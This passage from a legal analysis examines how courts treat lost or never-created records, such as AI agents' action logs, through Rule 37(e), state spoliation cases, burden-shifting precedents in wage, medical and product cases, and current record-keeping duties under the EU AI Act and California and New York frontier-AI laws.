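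The developer must also have failed to take reasonable steps to keep the log. The committee didn't expect perfection and told judges to consider a party's resources and experience of lawsuits, so judges should be less lenient with a large AI company than with an individual. Mistakes are often mundane, as in a case against the medical device company Medtronic. Several employees had been on a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting files, for another dispute. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* describes how they came off the hold when that dispute ended, and a two-year deletion schedule removed their older data before anyone put them on the hold for the new case.

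If other evidence can replace the log, the court takes no further measures. The dispensing system may have a copy of the agent's order for 50 mg, which would replace one entry but wouldn't show what prescription the agent had read.

The judge next considers prejudice, the harm that the loss does to the patient's case. The rule doesn't specify who must prove it. The committee thought it could be unfair to make a party prove the importance of a document that it never saw. If the judge finds prejudice, the rule allows measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. For example, the judge could exclude evidence that the lost log might have contradicted, such as an engineer's testimony that the agent always copies doses correctly. But the judge could not normally bar all of the developer's evidence on its central defence. The patient would still have the burden of proof and would have to meet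 it without the log.

A judge can impose the stronger remedies, from an adverse inference to a default judgment, only after finding that the developer intended to deprive the other party of the information. The other party does not have to prove separately that the loss hurt its case, because the committee thought that such intent also suggests that it did. Even after finding intent, the judge may choose a milder remedy.

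Courts take the requirement of intent seriously. EDRM's *Plaintiff Sold Her Cell Phone After Litigation Commenced* (2026) reports that an Illinois federal court held in *Hernandez v. DiBiaso* that a breach of the duty to preserve evidence doesn't prove intent, because otherwise every violation would count as intentional. But another Illinois federal ruling, in a dispute over insurance for opioid lawsuits, found that an insurer had intentionally failed to preserve emails and underwriting records. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) reports that the court ordered an adverse inference instruction and payment of legal fees, but declined to dismiss the insurer's defences. Accidental deletion can also lead to sanctions. Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation* reports that a New York federal court sanctioned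 an affiliate of the insurer Allianz after a software vendor deleted data by mistake.

### State courts

State courts have their own rules, and some require less than intent. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many corporate disputes, may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to a party that lost it recklessly. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026) describes a case that would also have met the federal standard, because the parties had deleted messages on a "vast scale" around the time they received requests for evidence. In *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), a dispute over alleged insider trading, the court sanctioned the defendants after finding they had been at least reckless in failing to keep text messages, according to the law firm Sidley.

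A New York state court went further in an asbestos case against a pipe manufacturer. A cost accountant at one of its plants had destroyed documents, and others had disappeared when the company moved. Goldberg Segalla's *NYCAL Court Grants Spoliation Motion Against Pipe Manufacturer* reports that the judge called the disappearance gross negligence "at a minimum", presumed the documents were relevant, and granted "the strongest adverse inference".

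The choice of court could therefore decide a case about a carelessly deleted log. A developer facing a large claim from a patient in another state can often move the case to federal court, where the 2015 rule displaces state law on when a judge may use these measures against a party that lost electronic information. The patient can still bring a separate lawsuit for spoliation if the state recognises one.

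### Lost AI logs and datasets

Courts have so far treated AI records like any other electronic files. Bush surveyed the rulings in July 2026 and found that no court had set a stricter preservation standard for them.

A 2025 ruling in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft concerned AI logs that the newspaper had lost. The logs came from ChatExplorer, the newspaper's internal tool for using OpenAI's models. The newspaper's lawyers had ordered staff to keep them, but an employee mistakenly thought the system already stored them for a year, when it kept them for only 90 days. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for all the logs and for four hours of testimony about the newspaper's efforts to preserve them. The judge refused both requests. Rule 37(e) did not apply to the accidental loss because the logs were irrelevant to the case.

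The judge cited an earlier decision requiring a party seeking sanctions to show that the lost information would have affirmatively supported its claim. The pharmacy patient would find it very hard to meet a strict version of that test because she doesn't know what her log contained.

A dispute over deleted training data centered on legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018 and that the company used them to make two datasets, Books1 and Books2, for training its models. OpenAI deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before authors sued it. Its lawyers first told the authors that OpenAI deleted the datasets because nobody was using them, but later argued that the reasons were privileged.

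In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up its privilege over communications about the deletion. District Judge Stein overturned that ruling in February 2026, but agreed with Wang that the authors had not shown enough to defeat the privilege by arguing that OpenAI committed spoliation when it deleted the data despite "substantial legal uncertainty". By then OpenAI had recovered versions of the datasets and handed them over, although the authors considered them incomplete.

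Stein was deciding who could see OpenAI's legal communications, not whether to punish the deletion. But his ruling shows a difficulty with the federal rule, because the best evidence of why a company deleted something may be a conversation with its lawyers that the other side may never see.

The largest dispute is over ChatGPT conversations. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). In March 2026, she ordered it to hand over 88 million logs but postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

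The *Times* and other publishers then filed a motion for sanctions in July. In it, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them, and kept deleting logs after Wang's order. They say these deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million conversations, about 5%, in a sample of 20 million that it had agreed to provide.

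The plaintiffs want the court to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles in ChatGPT's answers. They also want it to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise and to tell the jury that the finding is binding. This would be harsher than a missing-records presumption, because OpenAI could not rebut it.

The publishers rely partly on the intent provision of Rule 37(e) and partly on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a discovery order. Rule 37(b) lets a judge treat facts as established, and its text doesn't require an intent to deprive anyone of evidence. A claimant who gets a preservation order early may therefore avoid a dispute over intent if the developer disobeys it.

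Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for some of the newspapers, told the Associated Press that the motion seeks to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI filed its opposition on 13 August. It accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

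In May 2026, a federal court in Alabama imposed severe sanctions, including a suspension, on a lawyer who had deleted ChatGPT logs. Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs* reports that the lawyer deleted them to hide the source of fake legal citations. The lawyer was a user of the AI, not its developer, and the motive was unusually plain. It will seldom be as plain when a company deletes logs on an automatic schedule.

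### The pharmacy log in federal court

What the patient could get from a federal court depends mainly on when and why her log disappeared.

| What happened to the log | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The schedule deleted it on day 30, before anyone complained | No remedy |
| The pharmacy complained on day 10, but nobody paused the schedule | Measures to cure the prejudice, but no adverse inference |
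| Someone deleted it after the complaint to keep it from the patient | Adverse inference, mandatory presumption or default judgment |
| The agent never produced a log | The rule does not apply |

Her case belongs in the first row. The committee told judges to consider how much notice a party had that litigation was likely and that the particular information would be relevant. She could argue that a company whose agent handles thousands of prescriptions should expect some patients to sue, and so should keep every log. But a general risk of lawsuits probably isn't enough, or every company that sells anything dangerous would have to keep all its data.

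This gives developers a reason to prefer short deletion schedules. If patients typically take six weeks to discover that an agent caused their injuries, a developer with a 30-day schedule will usually have deleted the logs before any duty to preserve them begins.

A Justice Department memorandum of 3 December directs federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did (Robinson 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). It also mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which a model's provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. But the memorandum creates no duty to keep records, so the patient couldn't use it to show that the developer had one.

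The case in the last row of the table is the hardest for her. Even if she found an email in which the developer's managers decided not to build a log because it might help people sue them, she would have no remedy under Rule 37(e). She would need some other law that required the developer to build a log.

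## When has the law presumed facts against someone who never kept the record?

Rule 37(e) would not help the patient if the developer had never built a log. In other areas of law, courts and legislatures have written rules that do more for people in her position, including unpaid workers whose employers didn't record their hours, patients whose surgeons wrote no notes, and a child hurt by a bottle that its maker hadn't properly checked. These rules differ in what they presume, and some would help her much more than others.

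### Unrecorded hours

A leading American example is the Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). The company employed about 1,200 people at a Michigan pottery plant. They could punch in during the 14 minutes before a shift, and the company paid them from the next quarter hour. Someone who punched in at 6:46 a.m., took a lunch break and punched out at 4:14 p.m. got eight hours' pay, 56 minutes less than the time on the clock. Seven employees and their union sued for overtime under the Fair Labor Standards Act, which also required employers to keep records of working hours.

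The company's time cards recorded when employees clocked in and out, not when they worked. After clocking in, employees walked up to 890 feet to their benches, put on aprons, taped their arms and sharpened tools. Nobody had recorded how long that took, and a lower court dismissed the case because the workers could offer only an estimated average.

The Supreme Court thought this standard rewarded employers for keeping bad records. It held that a worker must first prove that he did work for which he wasn't properly paid. He then needs only enough evidence to show the amount of that work "as a matter of just and reasonable inference". The employer can respond with evidence of the precise amount or evidence that the worker's estimate is unreasonable. If it has neither, the court may award an approximate sum. The same rule applies to an employer that made an honest mistake about what counted as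 work.

The Court specified that the damage in such a case is certain and only its amount is in doubt. The pottery workers still lost on several points. The Court accepted a finding that production began at the scheduled hour, and it gave them nothing for waiting time because they hadn't proved that they had to be there. The Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 then removed most walking and preparation time from the paid day but didn't change the rule about missing records.

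Seventy years later the Court applied that rule to Tyson Foods, a meat-packing company that had kept no records of the time its employees spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The employees relied on a study by an industrial-relations expert, and Tyson did not challenge the study's statistical validity, according to Quimbee's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*. The Court ruled 6–2 for the employees, according to SCOTUSblog's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*.

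The study helped to prove that Tyson owed some employees overtime at all, as well as how much. For example, if an employee has 39 recorded hours over five days, adding the average of 18 minutes a day for the gear brings the week to 40.5 hours, which is over the threshold for overtime. Sutherland's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* describes the limit the Court set: a group of employees may use such evidence if one of them could have used it to prove liability in a case of his own. Mollen and Handon (2016), in *Statistical Sampling Evidence Might, or Might Not, Be Admissible in Class Actions*, stressed that admissibility depends on the purpose of the sample and the kind of claim.

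*Mt. Clemens* helps the pharmacy patient little, because the Court still required the workers to prove that they had done the work. The pottery workers knew that they had walked to their benches. The patient can't take the equivalent step because she doesn't know whether the agent changed her dose.

She might try Tyson's method instead and rerun the agent to find its average error rate. But every worker in the Tyson case put on protective gear, so the average was a fair estimate for each of them. If an agent garbles one order in 1,000 and handles 5,000 orders, about five patients will get the wrong dose, and she can't tell from the average which five. The wage cases would be more useful to a pharmacy that had already proved the agent was garbling orders and wanted to recover the cost of correcting them. The pharmacy could estimate the number of bad orders, and the developer without a log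 couldn't object that the estimate was rough.

### The surgeon's note

Florida's burden-shifting instruction, which the Walgreens jury heard, comes from the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin* (1987). Gregoria Valcin had a sterilization operation at Jackson Memorial Hospital. A year and a half later, she nearly died from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. A surgeon's operative note normally describes the procedure almost stitch by stitch. The note for Valcin's operation was missing or inadequate, and her only medical expert could not say whether the surgeon had been careless.

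A lower appeals court held that if the hospital proved that nobody had omitted or lost the note on purpose, the jury would presume that the surgeon had been negligent, and the hospital could rebut that presumption. If somebody had done so on purpose, the presumption would be conclusive and Valcin would win on liability. The Florida Supreme Court struck down the conclusive presumption because it violated due process by denying the hospital any chance to respond, and because judges already had other sanctions for deliberate interference with evidence.

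The court kept the rebuttable presumption. Florida's evidence code allows such a presumption to shift either the burden of producing evidence or the burden of persuasion (Florida Senate, *Classification of rebuttable presumptions*, 2017). If only the burden of producing evidence shifted, a surgeon could defeat the presumption just by testifying that he remembered a normal operation, much as the developer's engineer could in the pharmacy case. The court therefore shifted the burden of persuasion.

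The most useful part of *Valcin* for the AI debate is the court's admission that a missing note, however suspicious it looks, is not enough to support a logical inference that the surgeon operated carelessly. The court shifted the burden anyway, to put the two sides on an equal footing and to serve a public policy that surgeons should write adequate notes.

The court also limited the rule to patients who first satisfy the judge that the missing record hinders them from making a basic case. A missing surgical note doesn't matter, for example, if a patient's only complaint is that nobody warned her of the risks. Hospitals had a legal duty to maintain the records, but only surgeons could write the notes, and most surgeons were independent contractors. The court said it would generally be unfair to penalize a hospital for a contractor's omission. The pharmacy and the developer have much the same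 relationship, so a presumption against the pharmacy would punish it for the absence of a log that only the developer could have made.

The Alaska Supreme Court took the rule further in *Sweet v. Sisters of Providence in Washington* (1995). In January 1986, Jacob Sweet's parents brought their nine-day-old son to Providence Hospital in Anchorage with an infection. About a day later he had a long seizure, and he has severe brain damage. The hospital could not find the nursing records for the day before the seizure. They would have shown what the nurses observed, which drugs they gave and when, and perhaps how long his drip had been out of order. His parents say they reported his "stiffening spells" all day, but the doctor remembered hearing much less.

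The trial judge made the hospital prove that it had not been negligent but left the parents to prove causation. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the burden on causation should have shifted too, because the missing records made it just as hard to connect any mistake with the injury. The presumption would not apply if the jury found that the hospital had an excuse for losing the records. The court saw no need for a separate claim over the lost records because shifting the burden was a sufficient remedy.

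The hospital still won, because the jury found that it had proved its care was adequate, so the error over causation made no difference. Its remaining evidence included doctors' notes, laboratory results and the intensive care records. The defendants called eleven physicians as experts and the parents called five. An AI developer that had lost its action log but kept thorough evaluation records might likewise be able to prove that it was not careless. A developer with neither would find this far harder. *Sweet* is only one verdict, but it shows that a shifted burden does not mean automatic defeat.

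*Sweet* concerned records that later disappeared. The court said in a footnote that the same approach applies when someone breaches a duty to create a record, and cited its 1964 decision about a surgeon whose notes lacked detail. Later Alaska cases have neither widened the remedy nor withdrawn it. ALFA International's *Hospitality & Retail* (2021) reports that the court has considered allowing an adverse inference for negligent loss as an alternative, but has not yet approved one.

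### Two medical codes

Germany has a narrower rule, in section 630h(3) of its Civil Code, in force since 2013. If a patient's file contains no record of an important and medically necessary measure and its result, the court presumes that the practitioner did not take that measure. The same presumption applies if the practitioner failed to keep the file for the required period, usually ten years after treatment ends. The practitioner can rebut it by proving that the measure took place, perhaps with testimony from a nurse who was in the room. The patient still has to prove that omitting the measure was a mistake and, normally, that the mistake caused her injury. If the mistake was gross, a separate presumption covers causation.

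This rule suits evaluation records well. If the developer has no record of testing whether its agent copies doses correctly, the court would presume that it ran no such test. That presumption is modest and quite likely to be true, and a developer that did run the test should be able to find some trace of it. The rule works less well for action logs. It would help the patient argue that the agent never asked a pharmacist to confirm the dose, because a court could treat an unlogged question as one the agent didn't ask. But she also needs to prove something the agent did, and a rule that treats unrecorded acts as not done would, if anything, count against her.

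German courts also consider how reliable a record is. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled on an eye doctor's electronic file kept in software that let users change entries without leaving a trace. It held that such a file is not positive evidence that the doctor carried out the examination it describes. A developer whose logs can be changed without a trace could expect the same treatment, which is a reason to use something like the hash chain.

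Article 1222 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, presumes that the hospital was at fault, rather than that it skipped a particular step. The presumption applies when a patient is harmed and the hospital conceals or refuses to provide the relevant records, or loses, forges, alters or illegally destroys them. An earlier statute had the same presumption but did not mention lost records. The patient must still prove that the fault caused the harm, and the article doesn't specify how a hospital can rebut the presumption.

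If an AI law copied the Chinese list, it would cover a developer that lost its log or refused to hand it over. The list doesn't mention records that were never made. A hospital that never wrote the record might fall under another part of the article, which presumes fault where a hospital has broken the rules on diagnosis and treatment, but an AI law would need to address this case explicitly. It would also need to specify whether routine deletion after 30 days is "illegal" destruction, which depends on whether another rule required the developer to keep the log for longer.

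### The lemonade bottle

In June 1988 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a reusable lemonade bottle that burst and badly injured a young child. Such bottles go from the filling plant to shops and homes and back many times, and each time the plant refills them with a drink under pressure. A fine crack in the glass can make one explode.

The crack might have been there when the bottle left the plant, in which case the company was to blame, or someone might have knocked the bottle afterwards. Under the ordinary rule, the child had to prove that the defect existed when the company released the bottle, which is hard to do from broken glass. The court held that a company that refills bottles with a known tendency to burst must examine their condition before they leave and secure the findings. If it has not done so, it must prove that the crack arose later.

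The reversal covers only the origin of the defect, so the claimant still has to show that a defect made the bottle burst. The court explained in a 1992 decision that the company needs an inspection procedure that establishes the condition of each bottle and, as far as technically possible, removes unsound ones. It did not require the company to keep a file on every bottle.

The bottle case is the closest precedent for an AI model released without proper tests. As with a bottle, a fault in an agent may arise before or after release. If a pharmacy's agent confuses weekly and daily doses, the developer may have shipped the model with that fault, or the pharmacy may have caused it by editing the system prompt. If the developer never tested the model on dosage instructions, a court that followed the bottle case would make the developer prove that the fault came later. Only the developer could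 have checked the model before release, just as only the bottler could inspect the glass. It may even be easier to demand tests from the developer, since one set covers every customer who uses that version, while the bottler has to inspect each bottle.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, an inspector can check a particular bottle for cracks, but no set of tests covers everything that users might ask of an agent. A developer could test for months and still miss the patient's kind of request, so a court would have to decide how much testing was enough. Second, because of the 1992 decision, the bottle case is a better precedent for untested models than for undocumented ones. A developer that could prove it had tested properly would have done what the German court asked, even if it had written nothing down.

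### Noise and asbestos

English law has a gentler rule for employers who failed to take measurements. Thomas Keefe worked as a ship's cook for more than 35 years, over 20 of them with the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company, and lost some of his hearing. The company never measured the noise in its galleys, and it had disposed of the ships before he made his claim. It knew that noise could be a problem, since it gave ear protectors to its engine-room staff. Keefe died before the case finished, and his widow continued it. The trial judge found for the company because nobody had proved that the noise was excessive.

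The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2010. The High Court's *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd* (2019) quotes Lord Justice Longmore's reasoning that an employer that breaches its duty to measure noise is badly placed to insist that the noise was acceptable. He concluded that a court should judge "a claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's evidence critically". Keefe had described the noise in some detail, while a captain had said more generally that the boats weren't that noisy. Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* reported that the court awarded Keefe's widow £3,000 plus interest.

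The *Keefe* approach changes how a judge weighs the evidence but doesn't, strictly speaking, presume any fact, so the claimant still needs some evidence. Keefe could testify about the galley because he had worked there for years. The patient never saw the agent at work, but her doctor may testify that he typed 5 mg. A judge who followed *Keefe* would believe the doctor more readily and be more critical of the testimony of the developer's engineer.

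Brian Mackenzie's case exposed a weakness in the rule. He was an electrician at an aluminium factory in Swansea in the 1960s and 1970s, and the company produced no noise surveys. An engineer instructed by both sides used his own experience and a 1989 survey of a different aluminium plant, and thought Mackenzie's average exposure was unlikely to have exceeded 90 decibels. The county court dismissed the claim, but the High Court overturned that ruling because it thought the missing surveys entitled Mackenzie to a benevolent reading of his evidence.

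The Court of Appeal then restored the dismissal. CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal clarifies approach to findings of fact* (2019) explains that it was impossible to tell whether the company had never carried out surveys or had carried them out and lost them over the decades. There was therefore no finding that the company had breached its duty, which began only in 1973 or 1974. The court also preferred an expert's estimate from a comparable factory to an inference from the missing records, especially because Mackenzie had exaggerated.

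A defendant that leaves it unclear whether it kept records can therefore do better than one that admits it kept none. The court seems to have seen this danger, because it told future defendants to state whether surveys were never taken or had been lost. Any rule for AI should require the same of developers from the start. The patient cannot tell whether her log was deleted, lost or never made, and she shouldn't have to guess correctly to get the presumption. *Mackenzie* also suggests that a developer might avoid the rule by offering logs from other pharmacies that used the same agent, as the engineer used a survey from another factory. Like reruns, these would be weak evidence about a single rare error.

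In *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (2025), the Court of Appeal narrowed *Keefe* again. Elaine Johnstone worked in a garage's office from 1982 to 1989 and died in 2019 of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The garage admitted that mechanics in its workshop, across a yard from her office, had blown asbestos dust about with compressed air, but denied that this had materially increased her risk. Her husband's expert estimated one mechanic's exposure at nearly five times the figure given by the garage's expert. The husband argued that the judge should have accepted the higher figure because the garage had no air monitoring records.

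Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025) reproduces the court's reasons for refusing to draw the inference. The regulations took effect in March 1988, so the duty to keep such records covered only about a fifth of her time at the garage. The records would have shown measurements of the air in the workshop, but she worked in the office. Unless exposure had passed a set level, the garage had to keep them for only five years, so it could lawfully have thrown them out by about 1995. The court also objected that the inference would have forced the judge to accept calculations that didn't fit the facts he had found.

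Retention periods are the most worrying point for people harmed by AI. Mesothelioma can take decades to appear, and the record that would have explained it could lawfully be discarded long before then. If a law required developers to keep logs for one year, and the patient connected her injury with the agent after two, a court that reasoned as in *Johnstone* would not presume anything against the developer. The retention period therefore needs to be at least as long as people typically take to discover the harm and make a claim.

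### The interview notes

In the American case of *Byrnie*, a retention rule helped the claimant. Robert Byrnie applied to teach art for the school board of Cromwell, Connecticut, and sued for age and sex discrimination after the board chose someone else. The board had destroyed its ranking sheets and interview notes, according to Casemine's *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell*. A federal regulation required employers to keep such records for two years, according to Public Personnel Law's *Destruction of records that may be relevant in pending litigation* (2011).

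In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), the Second Circuit revived part of Byrnie's case. It held that breaking a retention rule could count as the breach of duty required for an adverse inference, if the claimant belongs to the group the rule protects. Byrnie also had other evidence, including better credentials than the successful candidate and inconsistencies in the board's explanations. Wiggin and Dana's *Employer's Failure to Keep Records May Result in Liability or Discrimination* (2001) warned employers that destroying such records could not only weaken their defence but also lead a court to infer that the records would have helped the employee.

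The patient might not meet the requirement about the protected group. If a law requires action logs so that people injured by AI agents can find out what happened, she plainly qualifies. But if its purpose is to help a regulator supervise developers, or to help companies detect hackers, the developer will argue that the rule wasn't written to protect her. The legislature could prevent that argument by adding one sentence saying that the law also protects injured people. The 2015 version of Rule 37(e) also weakened *Byrnie* for electronic notes.

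### Did anyone keep better records as a result?

Both *Mt. Clemens* and *Valcin* rest partly on the hope that employers and hospitals will keep proper records. No study appears to have tested this by comparing record-keeping before and after any of these rules took effect, or between places with and without them.

The little evidence on whether these presumptions improve record-keeping comes from people with a case to argue. AARP (2015), an American organisation for older people, filed a brief in the Tyson case with a section headed "Many Workers Are Not Getting Paid Due To Improper Employer Recordkeeping". That was nearly seventy years after *Mt. Clemens*, and Tyson, a very large employer with lawyers to advise it, had no record of the time in dispute. So the rule didn't end the problem, though records might have been worse without it, and an employer may simply have disagreed about which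 minutes counted as work. Medical records have changed enormously since 1987, but electronic systems and insurers' demands would have changed them anyway.

### What the rules have in common

Nearly all of these rules begin with a duty that existed before the dispute. Wage law required the pottery to record hours, and health regulations required the hospitals to maintain files. *Mackenzie* and *Johnstone* show how closely judges will examine when such a duty began and ended. The bottle case is the exception, because no statute required bottlers to secure their findings and the court derived the duty from the danger of the product. A court could do the same for an AI agent that handles medicines, but few developers could have predicted it, and the argument would be much weaker for an agent that books restaurants.

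The missing record must also bear on the fact in dispute. An action log clearly bears on whether the agent changed the dose, and evaluation records bear on whether the developer was careful. If the old model version is missing, a court should hesitate to presume that the agent made this error, because rerunning that version couldn't settle what happened on the day. A missing record of training data would have almost no connection with the patient's tablets, so a presumption based on it would only punish the developer for failing to keep it.

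Finally, the gap has to damage the claimant's ability to prove her case. In *Valcin*, the judge had to find that it did before the burden could shift, and *Mt. Clemens* applies only where employees lack convincing substitutes for the employer's records. Suppose the pharmacy's own edit history shows the prescription at 5 mg all day, but the dispensing system has an order for 50 mg. The patient can then show without the log that the dose changed between the prescription and the order. She might still need the presumption to show that the agent, rather than the software that carried its order, was responsible.

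The rules differ on fault. Under *Mt. Clemens* an honest mistake is no excuse, while the hospital in *Sweet* could have avoided the presumption with a good reason for losing the records. Neither case requires the intent that Rule 37(e) does, so the patient would prefer almost any of these rules to Rule 37(e). But the developer can make a simpler argument against all of them except the bottle case, which is that no law required it to make the log or to keep it for more than 30 days.

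## Which records must AI developers keep today?

That argument is currently correct for most AI agents. The European Union passed a law requiring logs for some AI systems, but postponed the requirement in July 2026. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to keep certain documents, but not logs of what those models do for customers.

### Logs and files under the AI Act

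The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside body's approval under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market under its own name the "provider", which in the pharmacy case is the developer.

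The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

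For every other system, the article doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or model versions. The developer of a high-risk dispensing agent might log only errors and warnings, which would leave no record of a 50 mg order that went through without an error. Technical standards may eventually settle how much detail is enough. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to records.

Two other articles require companies to keep these logs, in almost identical terms. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* covers providers, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Each company must keep the logs under its control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the pharmacy may have no logs under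 its control to keep.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also inform the provider immediately. This early warning might save the patient's log, but Article 26 doesn't require either company to stop deleting logs when an incident occurs.

*Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep its technical documentation, quality-management files and official approvals for ten years after the system goes on the market. The technical documentation includes dated and signed test reports, so evaluation records would be kept much longer than the logs. The provider must make all this available to national authorities, but the article gives injured people no right to see it.

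### The postponement

The first of these duties should have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 or 26, though it lets small and mid-sized companies file simpler technical documentation.

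A system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to log anything, provided it didn't significantly change the design. That condition is hard for AI companies to meet because they often replace the model behind a product. Many of these cases could depend on whether a new model version counts as a significant change in design, which the amended article doesn't define.

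Under the Omnibus, most of the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, which probably includes pharmacy dispensing robots. The Commission must write similar requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Articles 12 and 19 of the Act, but they don't have to reflect Articles 18 and 26.

### General-purpose models

The Omnibus left in place the documentation duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. According to the amended timetable in *Article 113*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although the provision on fines started later. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

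The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found, and to give these records to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Most models released with open weights under a free licence are exempt. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every covered developer to record basics such as the architecture, the training data and the computing power used. It requires a detailed account of evaluation methods and results only for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale.

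Article 53 sets no retention period, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. Companies that sign it agree to keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model went on the market (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025, AGORA copy). They must also keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, and incident reports for at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

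The Commission accepts the Code as a way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

None of this requires a developer to log what a model does for a particular customer. The documentation may also be too general for a court. The safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) recognises that one model can have many versions, with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards, so a file about the model might not describe the version that ordered the patient's tablets.

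### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" developers, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers may redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from these documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

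That duty requires the company to keep only the full text of what it chose to write in its public documents, not action logs, model weights or raw test results.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York has the same five-year rule for redacted information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred. California normally allows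 15 days.

The earlier version of New York's law would have been more useful in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) said it would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and keep the auditor's report for the life of the model plus five years. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* added that developers would have had to keep safety documentation detailed enough for such an audit, and contrasted this with California, which has no general audit requirement. The amendment then rewrote New York's law to follow California's model.

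In both states the attorney general enforces these rules, so an injured person cannot sue a developer for breaking them. The patient could still ask for the unredacted documents in discovery if she could show they were relevant to her claim. They might reveal how the developer assessed the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but they would be unlikely to mention tablets.

### Hiring software and cars

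A few rules for particular sectors come much closer to what she needs. Since 1 October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep automated-decision data for four years, a year longer than applicants normally have to file a discrimination complaint with the state. The rule covers the inputs and outputs of software used to make employment decisions, including data about individual applicants whom a screening tool rejected. But it applies to employers, who are deployers, and a software vendor may hold data that its customers never see.

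EU law has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. They record speed, braking and other details just before, during and just after a collision. The data are anonymous, and the regulation reserves them for accident research by national authorities, so they are of little use to someone who wants to sue.

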